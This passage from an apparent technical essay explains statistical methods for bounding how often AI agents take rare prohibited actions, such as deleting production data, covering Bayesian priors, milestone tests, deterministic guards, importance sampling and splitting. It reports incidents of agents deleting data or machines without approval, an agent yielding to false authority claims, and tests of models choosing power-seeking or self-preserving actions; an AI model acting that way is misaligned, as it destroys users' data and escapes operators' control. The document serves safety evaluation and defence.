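The company can run many copies of the agent in parallel, so money will limit its testing long before time does. The cost in each row also covers only one version. If the company releases a new version every month and earlier evidence doesn't carry over, showing that each version causes no more than one deletion a month would cost $72 million a year and take three test runs for every run sold.

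At two cents a run, perhaps with a simulated database, the $6 million test would cost $60,000. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that faster computers had already made very long simulated tests feasible. They added that other doubts then limit confidence, such as whether the test harness and the oracle (their word for the grader) are completely trustworthy.

Testing can also be enough when a system is rarely used. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing to their standard would take more than a million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but only 16 days for one that receives one input a month and can be tested ten times a second. If the database agent made only 1,000 runs a month, its $6,000 budget would be enough to show that it makes at most one deletion a month. The case against relying on tests alone applies to systems that are used far more than their developers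 can test them, including most widely used AI agents.

### Evidence from before the test

Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that nothing is known about the car's safety before its first mile. Researchers who revisited their question thought this unrealistic. One of them, quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a post on a system-safety mailing list, argued that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking "abundant precautions" that justify some confidence before it operates. On this view, the useful question is how much test driving adds to that confidence.

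The Bayesian limits above each needed a complete prior, which an engineer can seldom defend in detail. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) gives an example of what an engineer might say instead: "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is smaller than 10⁻³." Infinitely many priors fit that statement. Conservative Bayesian inference uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion after the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies this method to Kalra and Paddock's problem.

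Suppose the database company wants 95% confidence that its agent's failure rate is below one in a million runs (b). Before testing, it is 80% confident (θ) that the rate is no higher than one in ten million (g).

The least favourable prior puts the whole 80% exactly at g, because a good agent with that rate is less likely to produce a clean record than a better one. It puts the other 20% just above b. An agent there is unacceptable, but it produces clean records more often than any other unacceptable agent. After n clean runs, Bayes' theorem then gives the company's confidence that the rate is no higher than b as

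θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

This reaches 95% after about 1.7 million clean runs. The number depends heavily on the prior confidence.

| Prior confidence in a rate of 1 in 10 million or less | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence in 1 in a million | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 million | $11.4 million |
| 50% | 3.3 million | $6.5 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million | $3.5 million |
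| 90% | 830,000 | $1.7 million |
| 94% | 214,000 | $430,000 |
| 95% | none | $0 |

With a prior confidence of 50%, the company needs more runs than the 3.0 million required by the zero-failure formula. The prior claim also has to be stricter than the target. If the company were 80% confident only that the rate was below one in a million, the least favourable prior would place its probability just below and just above that rate, and no number of clean runs would raise the company's confidence above 80%.

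*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) compares prior confidences of 10% and 90% for a driverless car and similarly concludes that the method could reduce testing to a feasible level if the developers are already relatively confident in the vehicle.

The obvious objection is that the decision to release the agent then depends almost entirely on the prior. The database company can manage 3,000 runs, and if all are clean, the formula raises its confidence only from 80% to 80.04%. Littlewood and Strigini were pessimistic about the usual sources of such a prior. They wrote that engineers have little hard evidence of how much good practice improves the chances of success, and that users of IEC 61508, a major safety standard, could not agree what following it shows about a finished system.

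An earlier version's record in use is a better source of evidence. Three million clean runs by last quarter's agent are as informative about that agent as $6 million of tests, provided someone would have noticed a deletion. Applying those runs to a new version requires a further claim, such as that the change made the agent no worse. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes recent extensions of conservative Bayesian inference that support this argument for driverless cars under stated assumptions about improvement. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, do not assume that tests are independent, and have the assessor also state a degree of belief that executions depend on one another.

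The same 2026 paper describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which developers release a system in stages and use its safe operation so far to justify the next stage. The database company could start with 1% of its traffic, or 10,000 runs a month. If its 3,000 tests were clean, the upper bound for the first month would be about 10 deletions instead of 998. Three clean months would supply the 30,000 runs needed to rule out a rate of one in 10,000. This costs the company far less than testing, but the first customers bear a risk that the tests could not rule out.

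### Splitting the task into milestones

Some harmful outcomes require several steps, and testers can measure each step separately. Suppose the database agent can make an unapproved deletion only in two steps, as in the PocketOS incident. It first starts using an overly broad access token, then uses it to delete the data. The company starts 1,500 test runs just before the first step and another 1,500 with the agent already holding the token. The agent doesn't take the next step in any of the runs.

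If each step had a probability of one in a thousand, 3,000 clean runs would still happen 5% of the time. No other pair of probabilities that passes this test has a larger product, so the 95% bound on completing both steps in one run is about one in a million. The company would have met its one-a-month target for $6,000 instead of $6 million. (Multilevel splitting, a simulation technique, also multiplies the probabilities of intermediate steps, but it estimates a rate where this method bounds one.)

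In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) worked out what such records prove when an agent can try repeatedly. They studied evaluations of dangerous capabilities, where testers hope the agent will fail. The testers divide a dangerous task into milestones and start the agent several times from a prepared state at the beginning of each milestone. A "clean sheet" means that every attempt failed.

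How strongly a test with no prohibited actions supports a low rate depends on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails. Let p be the chance that an attempt passes any given one of k milestones. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, it must pass all k in a row, and for small p its chance of finishing within B attempts is about Bp^k. If it keeps its progress, it needs only k successes in any of the B attempts, and the chance is about (Bp)^k/k!, which grows much faster with B.

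Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied their method to 2024 results from Phuong and colleagues. Two of Google's Gemini models had each failed all ten unaided attempts at each of the four milestones in a task called "Implement paper". If a model is equally likely to pass each milestone, its 40 failures show with 97.5% confidence that this probability is at most about 8.8%. Raising that limit to the fourth power gives an upper limit of about one in 16,600 on the chance of passing all four in a row. Establishing the same limit directly would take about 61,000 complete runs.

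The next question in the reanalysis was how many attempts the model could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%. An attempt here means one try at one milestone.

| If an attempt fails | Attempts covered at 97.5% confidence |
|---|---|
| The agent returns to the start | 169 (185 by a computer-assisted proof) |
| The agent keeps the milestones it has passed | 10 |

The figure of 10 is easy to check, because at 8.8% per attempt, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in 10 attempts and 1.2% in 11. The figure of 169 comes from a simpler upper bound that counts every place where an unbroken run of four successes could end. The computer-assisted proof calculates the risk more exactly. Part of the difference is probably because an agent that passes a milestone and then fails has used more than one attempt before it can start again.

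The gap widens as the number of attempts grows. For a million attempts at a four-milestone task and a risk limit of one in 10,000, the smallest certificate in the paper's comparison requires about 1,200 failed test attempts if the agent always starts again, but about 16 million if it keeps its progress. The database agent would normally start again on each new run, but an agent that writes a borrowed token into a project's configuration file keeps that progress for the next run.

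All of these results rest on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption: whatever happened earlier in deployment, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone is no higher than it was from the prepared state. Their tests do not check this assumption. An agent that reached a state by itself may have learned something on the way that the prepared version lacks. The paper cites earlier work in which milestone estimates understated how often agents completed whole tasks. The method also assumes that the agent cannot skip a milestone or take another route.

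A hidden common cause can make the assumption false even when the test results are accurate for each milestone. In the paper's counterexample, a hidden factor is present in a fraction r of campaigns (series of attempts). Every attempt succeeds when the factor is present and fails when it is absent. Tests from fresh campaigns give a success rate of r at each of two milestones. Multiplying these rates gives a probability of r² that the agent will complete both, but the true probability is r.

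For the database agent, the hidden factor might be a settings file, present in one run in a thousand, that the agent misreads as blanket permission. Each step would then have a measured rate of one in a thousand, and the predicted combined rate would be one in a million. The agent would make 1,000 unapproved deletions a month instead of the predicted one.

Butler and Finelli had raised the same difficulty about redundant software. Designers hoped to reach very low failure rates by having separate teams write three versions of a program and using the majority output, so the system would fail only if at least two versions were wrong on the same input. If each version fails independently on one input in a million, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested whether failures are independent by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. They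 found that versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

An experiment can disprove the assumption that versions fail independently, but Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment can establish it at very low failure rates. If versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Milestones reduce the testing needed only under a similar assumption about the steps of a task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues acknowledge that without any limit on how the steps can depend on each other, the method has no advantage over testing the whole task.

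### Blocking the action

The company can also place a check between the agent and the database, using ordinary code that inspects each command and blocks any deletion without recorded approval. Because the check always gives the same result for the same input, programmers can read it, test each of its branches and sometimes prove that it works. The company then has to show that the check is correct and that the agent cannot bypass it, rather than that the model almost never attempts a deletion.

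Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* (2026) reports a test of this approach on a demonstration agent for bank support. The policy required verified authorization before the agent read or changed any record with a sensitive risk tier, such as a VIP customer's. A deterministic check already enforced this correctly for deposit accounts. But Microsoft's developers later added services for loans, brokerage and client records, and those services never called the check.

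On 72 prompts, the agent violated the policy in 8% of cases. Adding a defensive instruction to its prompt reduced this to 6%. A general rule that checked the risk tier in every service reduced it to 0%, and none of the three versions blocked legitimate requests. Microsoft makes both the test generator and the enforcement tool, and it cautions that results from synthetic cases on a demonstration agent do not indicate how common violations are in production.

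Zero violations prove little by themselves. Even if all 72 prompts gave the agent an opportunity to violate the policy, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate would be 4.1%. The rule's code is better evidence, because it denies access whenever its conditions hold. Reading the code also shows where those conditions might not hold. In the part Microsoft published, a record with no risk tier counts as "standard", so this rule would not protect a VIP's record if that field were blank. The rule covers only tools on a list, so developers must remember to add new ones. It also runs after the tool call, so it can keep data from reaching the agent but can't stop a deletion.

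The database company's check would have to run before the command and cover every route to the data. A check on database commands alone would not have stopped the call to a cloud provider that deleted PocketOS's database. Removing deletion rights from the agent's credentials closes several routes at once, as long as the agent cannot find other credentials. The check must also compare the command's target with what the user approved. Otherwise it would have allowed the GPT-5.6 cleanup, where the user had approved deleting different machines.

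Littlewood and Strigini regard proofs and careful development as evidence that software has no faults at all, which is a different claim from a low failure rate. Suppose the company is 99% sure that its check has no gaps, and its tests show that at most 1,000 deletions are attempted a month. Even if a faulty check would stop nothing, the expected number of deletions is at most 10 a month. But that average combines a 99% chance of none with a 1% chance of up to 1,000 every month, so it should not reassure a company that could not survive the second outcome.

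Deterministic rules cannot catch some prohibited actions because they have no relevant data to check. Microsoft's agent also gave in to people who pressured it by falsely claiming authority, and no data field distinguished their requests from legitimate ones. Microsoft tried a stricter prompt and a separate classifier model on 120 new cases. Both reduced violations to 0%, but the agent with the stricter prompt mishandled 47% of the requests it should have handled normally, compared with 27% for both the classifier and the original agent.

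A classifier can make mistakes, so testers have to count its errors too. They can at least feed it forbidden requests directly, without waiting for the agent to encounter them. If it catches 3,000 out of 3,000, the upper bound on its miss rate is about one in a thousand. Multiplying this by the agent's own bound of one in a thousand would give a bound of one deletion in a million runs, but only if the classifier is no more likely to miss the requests that make the agent fail than it is to miss others.

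## Estimating rare rates with fewer runs: reweighting, splitting and extrapolation

A tester can estimate how often an agent deletes production data by making deletions more common by a known amount, then correcting the count to get the rate in ordinary use. A few thousand runs may then contain dozens of deletions. Physicists and engineers have estimated rare events this way for decades, and researchers have recently adapted their methods to language models. The reliability of the result depends on how much the company knows about where the failures are.

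### Importance sampling by hand

Suppose the database agent meets a half-finished backup in one production run in 10,000, and deletes data in one in 20 of those runs and never in any others. Its failure rate is then five in a million, and the company should expect five deletions a month. A random sample of 3,000 runs would have a 1.5% chance of including a deletion.

The company instead arranges its tests so that half of the 3,000 runs start with a half-finished backup. That condition is now 5,000 times as common as in production, so each deletion that follows it counts as 1/5,000 of a deletion. In 1,500 such runs, the agent deletes data about 75 times. The estimated rate is

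75 × (1/5,000) ÷ 3,000 = 0.000005,

which is correct.

Statisticians call this importance sampling. Let P(x) be the probability of a particular run x in deployment and Q(x) its probability in the test. Let h(x) be 1 if the run contains the prohibited action and 0 if it does not. The failure rate is the sum of P(x)h(x) over all possible runs. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

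p = Σ P(x)h(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x).

The right-hand side is an average over runs drawn from Q, in which each failure counts according to its weight, w(x) = P(x)/Q(x). After n test runs, the estimate is

(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)h(xᵢ).

Over many repetitions of the test, these estimates average exactly p, as long as Q gives a nonzero probability to every failure that can happen in deployment.

The choice of Q does affect how much the estimates vary. Their variance is

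(1/n) [Σ Q(x)w(x)²h(x) − p²].

For the database agent, this gives a standard error of 0.57 in a million, or about 11% of the rate. Random sampling would need about 15 million runs to be as precise and would cost $31 million instead of $6,000.

The ideal Q would produce only failures, in the same proportions as in deployment. Every weight would then equal p, so a single run would give p exactly. Nobody can use this Q, because calculating its weights requires already knowing p.

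### Failures outside the targeted condition

The test in this example needs fewer runs because the company knows that every deletion follows a half-finished backup. Suppose the agent also deletes data in one ordinary run in 100,000, for a reason nobody has thought of. The true rate is now 15 in a million. There is a 98.5% chance that the 1,500 ordinary runs in the test will show no deletions, in which case the company will again estimate about five in a million, with a standard error of about 11%. That estimate is a third of the true rate, and the company could not tell this from the results.

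In most of the remaining tests, one ordinary run contains a deletion. That deletion has a weight of almost 2, compared with 1/5,000 for a deletion after a half-finished backup, so it alone adds 667 in a million to the estimate. The estimator is still unbiased, because a 1.5% chance of adding 667 adds the missing 10 on average. But almost every individual estimate is far too low or far too high.

A company that needs an upper bound would have done better with random sampling. An agent that deletes data in one ordinary run in 500 has a 5% chance of completing 1,500 such runs without a deletion. The targeted test therefore cannot rule out about 2,000 deletions a month, about twice the bound of 998 from 3,000 clean random runs. Importance sampling measures a known danger in fewer runs by using fewer of them to look for dangers that nobody has identified.

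### The first tests on language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods on a problem small enough that they could check the answers. They gave three small transformers, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, random strings of tokens from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or English words. For each model and distribution, they picked 256 tokens that the model would rank first for between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured the true probabilities with 4.3 billion random inputs, then allowed each estimation method about 65,000 model calls.

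Two of the methods used importance sampling. They used the model's gradients, which indicate how changing each input token would affect the output, to find inputs more likely to produce the target token. Both were more accurate than the alternatives. One alternative split the model's final internal activations into two components and recombined them across samples as if they were independent, turning n real samples into n² artificial ones.

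A search for failures does not give their rate, but Wu and Hilton point out that any search method can become an importance sampling method if the tester can calculate the weights. The resulting method will also fail wherever the search fails. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed to make it infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen output. The probability of that output is still easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. They therefore remain interested in methods that don't search for examples, even though these did worse in their tests.

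The tests covered single-token outputs, and the model always chose the most likely token. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer worried about a particular token could filter it out. The failures that matter usually involve long outputs or actions in the world.

### Scoring estimates of tiny probabilities

Comparing these methods requires a measure of error other than the usual squared error, which does not work for very small probabilities. If the true probability is one in a million, estimates of one in ten million and zero have almost the same squared error, although the first is ten times too low and the second implies that the event never happens.

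Wu and Hilton used a formula based on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate p̂:

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

This is called the Itakura–Saito loss. It is zero for a perfect estimate and treats errors at one in a thousand and one in a billion alike. It also penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

| Estimate | Loss |
|---|---|
| 100 times too high | 3.6 |
| 10 times too high | 1.4 |
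| Exact | 0 |
| 10 times too low | 6.7 |
| 100 times too low | 94.4 |
| Zero | infinite |

The last row is a problem because several methods often estimate zero, which makes the loss infinite. Wu and Hilton avoided this by passing each method's estimates through a fitted curve. Parulekar and Liu object that fitting the curve requires the true probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice. They propose a loss that is large but finite at zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates. The penalty should reflect the harm each kind of error would do. For a release decision, underestimating the failure rate is usually worse, though a large overestimate could keep a safe system off the market.

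### Sampling from an altered model

Wu and Hilton varied the inputs, and each input always produced the same output. Angell and colleagues instead fixed the request and estimated the probability that a model would answer it harmfully. Ordinary sampling took more than three million answers per model, 10,000 for each of their 313 harmful requests.

To reduce this number, they altered a copy of each model so that it gave harmful answers more often, sampled answers from the copy and reweighted the results. To calculate an answer's weight, they divided the original model's probability for each token by the copy's, then multiplied these ratios together.

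With 1,000 samples per request, their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Across their experiments, they estimated that the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. They found similar reductions when measuring how often harmless questions led to invented facts or flattery of the user, with a greater reduction for flattery, which was rarer.

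A slightly altered copy produces few harmful answers, but a heavily altered one produces answers that the original would almost never write, which makes the weights erratic. Angell and colleagues chose the alteration settings using a tenth of the requests. For every model, these settings gave a lower error than the others they compared.

These checks cover only moderately rare answers, because Angell and colleagues left out requests for which the 10,000 samples contained no harmful answers. Even at one in a thousand, the reference figures are rough. If 10 of 10,000 samples are harmful, the 95% interval for the true probability runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The method also produced much smaller estimates that could not be checked by ordinary sampling, including five in a trillion for one request to the model Phi-4. For a reworded version of that request, the estimate was 0.15%, so even an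 accurate estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to what users will see.

### Splitting a rare event into stages

Some rare events are the last in a series of steps, each of them fairly common. If one run in ten gets from each step to the next, only one in a million completes six. In splitting, the tester runs the system up to the first step, drops the runs that did not reach it, copies those that did and continues from the copies. The tester repeats this at each step and multiplies the results:

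p = P(step 1) × P(step 2 given step 1) × … × P(step 6 given step 5).

If all the continuations were independent, 500 runs at each step, or 3,000 in total, would give a standard error of about a third of the true probability. Random sampling would need about nine million runs to get the same standard error.

Milestone tests also multiply the probabilities of separate steps, but they start from states that the tester has prepared, while splitting continues from states that the agent reached by itself. If a misleading settings file helped the agent through the first step, the copies contain that file too, so the estimate includes any effect it has on later steps. However, the later copies may all descend from a few early runs, in which case they provide much less information than the same number of separate runs.

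*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use splitting while a model is writing. The method starts many answers to the same prompt and gives them equal weights that add up to 1. At intervals, it pauses, sorts the partial answers into groups and evens out the group sizes by copying answers in small groups and dropping some from large ones. The answers in each group then share that group's total weight equally. The estimated probability of a harmful answer is the total weight of the harmful answers at the end.

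Suppose there are four partial answers, each with a weight of 1/4, and only one looks likely to turn harmful. The method draws two answers from the other three and gives each a weight of 3/8. It makes two copies of the risky answer and gives each a weight of 1/8. If one of these copies turns harmful and no other answer does, the estimated rate is 1/8.

Every continuation comes from the original model, so the tester needs no altered copy or probability ratios. The estimate is unbiased however the tester groups the answers, but poor grouping can make it less precise than ordinary sampling. Liu and colleagues tested this with a very small model that writes children's stories, using a classifier to identify toxic stories. For one opening, about 12.4 stories in a million were toxic. The table compares estimates that each used 14,336 samples.

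| Method | Average estimate, per million | Standard deviation, per million | Efficiency compared with ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling (calculated) | 12.4 | 29 | 1 |
| Weighted Ensemble, most efficient grouping shown | 12.9 | 20 | 2.16 |
| Weighted Ensemble, grouped by toxicity score | 18.6 | 48 | 0.38 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random groups | 21.4 | 70 | 0.18 |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 16.7 | 37 | 0.62 (calculated) |

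The most efficient version used the model's internal activations to group the early drafts and switched to the toxicity score later. It needed a little less than half as many samples as ordinary sampling, but its standard deviation was still larger than the quantity it was estimating. Grouping by toxicity score alone did worse than ordinary sampling, probably because it is hard to predict how a story will end from its beginning.

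The reference figure of 12.4 is also uncertain because it comes from about a million samples, of which only about 13 were toxic. A difference of a few percent from it therefore means very little. The poor result for Angell and colleagues' method comes from a competing team's test on a tiny model.

Liu and colleagues report results on Llama-3.1-8B for three types of harmful request. When activations were used for the early grouping, the Weighted Ensemble estimates differed from the reference by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. The tested probabilities ranged from 0.25% to 3.8%, so the results do not show how either method performs on much rarer failures.

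In another experiment, Liu and colleagues aimed each method at highly toxic stories, then broadened the definition of a failure by lowering the threshold and reused the same samples. For the original definition, Angell and colleagues' method was within about 3% of the reference. Under the broadest definition, it estimated 121 in a million against a reference of 289, because samples aimed at the worst stories contained too few milder ones. The Weighted Ensemble versions that used activations stayed within about 2%. The database company would face the same problem of a changed definition if it decided after sampling that overwriting a table counts as deleting it.

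### Splitting inside the model

Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to Wu and Hilton's single-token problem. Producing a single token involves no sequence of steps, so they use a score that increases as the target token gets closer to being the model's first choice. They start with a population of internal activations, discard those that score below a threshold and copy the rest. They then make small random changes to the copies, keeping them plausible under a distribution fitted to real activations. The threshold rises with each round until the target token comes first. The method is called adaptive because the current scores determine each new threshold.

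Working with activations avoids searching for input text. Wu and Hilton's importance sampling methods rely on that search, and for the rarest tokens they often found no suitable input and estimated zero. But an estimate from activations describes the fitted distribution, which may differ from the real one in the extreme region that matters. Parulekar and Liu traced some of their worst underestimates to this mismatch.

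When errors in either direction were penalized roughly equally, the splitting method did better than all the other methods on the one-layer and four-layer models, and about as well as Wu and Hilton's recombination method on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombination did better because it tends to overestimate. That tendency is a poor substitute for a deliberate safety margin, since the overestimate varies in size and is largest for the rarest events.

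### Forecasting from the worst queries

Reweighting and splitting estimate the probability of an event under a known distribution. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the worst queries in a small test to the worst in a much larger deployment. They rely on each query's elicitation probability, which is its chance of producing the behaviour. A query that has never produced a failure can still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. The highest of these probabilities show how close the model is to failing.

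Let Q(n) now stand for the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If ψ(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds, then for large n

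ln(1/n) = aψ(n) + b.

The constants a and b come from a straight line fitted to the ten highest scores in the test. Solving for the score and converting it back to a probability gives the forecast:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, and Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

(The paper prints the first of these with a minus sign before b, which does not follow from the previous equation.)

In practice, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 tasks, one task in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 100,000. Then −ln Q(n) falls from 13.8 to 11.5, a factor of about 0.83.

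| Number of tasks, n | −ln Q(n) | Elicitation probability that one task in n exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 11.5 | 1 in 100,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 9.6 | 1 in 15,000 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 8.0 | 1 in 3,000 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 6.7 | 1 in 800 (forecast) |

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated queries for each. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, so the longest forecasts covered nearly 1,000 times as many queries as the sample. In most of these tests, "failure" meant that the model produced one particular sentence, because the probability of a specific sentence can be calculated directly from the model's token probabilities.

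On average, the forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If the 1.7 average and the 72% describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts improved with larger samples. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the highest value among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

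The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Overestimates are safer than underestimates, but the method gives no margin of error for an individual forecast. A fit to only ten points can also change considerably if one point changes.

Jones and colleagues forecast aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once. This is more useful for a release decision than the highest elicitation probability, which is not a failure rate. They estimated aggregate risk by drawing elicitation probabilities from both the measured values and the forecast tail. With 1,000 test queries and deployments of up to 500,000 queries, the forecasts were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 20.

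A smaller experiment used any answer containing a key term in place of the single sentence, and estimated the probability of such an answer from 100 to 500 sampled answers per query. The average error for the worst query was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. These elicitation probabilities had to be higher than those for the single sentence, because an output with a probability much below one in 500 will rarely appear in 500 answers.

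The test closest to an agent's prohibited actions used multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received one of 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions), which gave it a role such as medical or sales assistant. It chose between two actions, one of which would gain it power, keep it running or move its own data elsewhere. Jones and colleagues used samples in which no system prompt had made the model favour the bad action to predict how often other system prompts would. Their predictions were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. They caution that answers to such questions may not reflect what a model does in more open-ended situations.

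All these forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries, and that the highest observed values can be used to predict still higher ones. Version A of the database agent fails only on one peculiar task, so a sample of 1,000 ordinary tasks would give elicitation probabilities of zero, leaving nothing to extrapolate from.

### A certified bound for physical systems

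Engineers who test vehicles and drones have combined importance sampling with a formal upper bound. Dietrich and colleagues (2026) present one such method in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, and the Norwegian certification company DNV describes it in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. They start with a set of conditions that a simplified model predicts to be safe, then check that set against a more realistic simulation.

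The first case is a car with adaptive cruise control following another car that may brake suddenly. Collisions occur only in a small region near the edge of the supposedly safe set, where the gap is too short for the speed. A statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts where this edge lies and selects new tests close to it, updating its prediction after each result.

The engineers then draw some test conditions from the dangerous region and the rest from normal operation, a combination DNV calls a defensive mixture. If a share α comes from the dangerous region, every condition is at least 1 − α times as common in the test as in normal use, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). This limit is 2 when α is 0.5 and 10 when α is 0.9. If the engineers tested only the dangerous region, the weights would have no limit, and the engineers would miss any failure outside that region.

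Finally, they calculate an upper bound on the failure probability at a chosen confidence level, such as 99.9%. DNV reports less variable estimates and tighter bounds than with random sampling, both in the cruise-control case and in a second case where a drone must stay within a range of heights. The bound depends on a realistic simulation and a correct assumed distribution of normal conditions.

With the defensive mixture, the database company still has the difficulty it had with ordinary runs. Failures outside the targeted region appear only in the normal part of the sample, and n runs without such a failure cannot bring the upper bound on the rate of these failures much below 3/n. Targeting tightens the overall bound when most of the uncertainty is about the known dangerous region. To certify a rate of one in a million with 3,000 runs, the engineers would also need evidence from outside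 the tests that other failures are even rarer than that.

Small changes also tend to affect physical systems more predictably than language models. A car that stops safely with a 30-metre gap will usually stop safely with 31 metres, so a few tests reveal a lot about nearby conditions. Merely rewording a prompt can change a language model's behaviour a great deal, so a map of dangerous prompts is likely to be much less reliable than a map of dangerous gaps and speeds.

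### Using these methods on an agent

None of these experiments involved a language model carrying out long tasks with tools. The method in the backup example, which changes the mix of tasks without changing the agent, is the easiest to transfer to that setting. The company needs to know how common each kind of task is in production and in the test, but it does not need access to the model's internals.

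Reweighting the agent's outputs is harder. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns, which multiplies the probability ratios for everything the model writes, but they did not test it. The user's replies do not affect the weight if the same simulator produces them for every version of the model. The same would be true of a simulated database. The company would still need the original model's parameters to make an altered copy, and for a reasoning model it would also need the token probabilities of the reasoning.

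Reweighting also becomes less reliable as outputs get longer. Suppose the logarithm of the probability ratio varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.05. Over 200 tokens, a typical variation changes the weight by a factor of about two. Over 20,000 tokens, which an agent making 200 tool calls might easily write, the factor is nearly 1,200, so a few runs would dominate the estimate. Altering the model only at the few points where it decides whether to delete something might help, if the testers can identify those points in advance.

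Splitting avoids these products. The company would have to save the complete state of a run, including the database and the agent's conversation, and restart it several times from the same point. It could group runs by how far they had got, for example whether the agent had found a powerful credential or connected to the production system. Splitting doesn't require token probabilities or activations, so it would work with a model that the company rents from another developer. But the toxicity-score result shows that an obvious measure of progress can make the estimate worse. Splitting also doesn't help if the agent deletes data without any warning steps, because the run then has no useful intermediate stage to restart from.

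Extrapolation requires elicitation probabilities, and for an agent the only general way to measure them is to repeat each task. Running 1,000 tasks 100 times each would cost $200,000 and would mostly fail to detect elicitation probabilities below one in 100. The company's budget of 3,000 runs would cover 100 tasks run 30 times each.

Changing the mix of tasks therefore looks like the most practical option for the company, but it needs accurate production records. If half-finished backups are twice as common as the records show, the estimate will be half the true rate, and running more tests won't reveal the mistake.

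## Targeted adversarial tests and what their coverage means

In a targeted adversarial test, testers choose conditions that make a particular prohibited action more likely. To find out whether half-finished backups can cause deletions, for example, the database company's testers can create one, run the agent and see whether it deletes anything. They don't need to know how common half-finished backups are in production.

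Suppose the agent deletes production data without approval in one run in 100,000 overall, but in 5% of runs under a certain condition. The chance that n runs under that condition include at least one deletion is

1 − 0.95^n.

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one deletion, the number of runs n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.95, or 58.4. The company needs 59 runs, which cost $118. Random sampling would take about 300,000 runs and $600,000 to give the same chance.

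| Failure rate under the condition | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A random sample may not include the condition. If the condition arises in one production run in 5,000, it accounts for every deletion in this example, yet there is a 55% chance that 3,000 random runs never include it.

A failure in a targeted test also takes fewer assumptions to interpret than a clean record does. Once a reviewer has confirmed the failure, the company knows that the agent can take the prohibited action under that condition, whether or not the runs were independent or typical of production. The transcript may show developers what to fix.

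Targeted tests find failures more often than random tests only if they target a condition that makes the agent more likely to fail. If the agent is equally likely to fail on any task, targeting makes no difference. Most of the work therefore goes into deciding which conditions to test.

### Building a suite for the database agent

Testers first have to turn the prohibition into an event that a grader can check. *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025), a draft framework for judging whether agents are ready for real use, separates hazards (bad things that might happen) from failure modes (the ways they might come about). For the database agent, the hazard is an unapproved deletion. The company could fail a run if the agent issues a command that would remove or overwrite production data, unless a person has already approved that command for that data.

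Each part of the definition settles a case that graders might otherwise dispute. "Issues" covers commands that do not succeed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an incident in which a command would have killed every process the model was allowed to kill if it had not timed out. "Remove or overwrite" covers backups and whole storage volumes as well as tables. "For that data" would have covered GPT-5.6's cleanup of the wrong machines.

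The company then lists conditions that could lead to a deletion:

- Ambiguous authority: the agent has something that resembles approval but doesn't cover the deletion.
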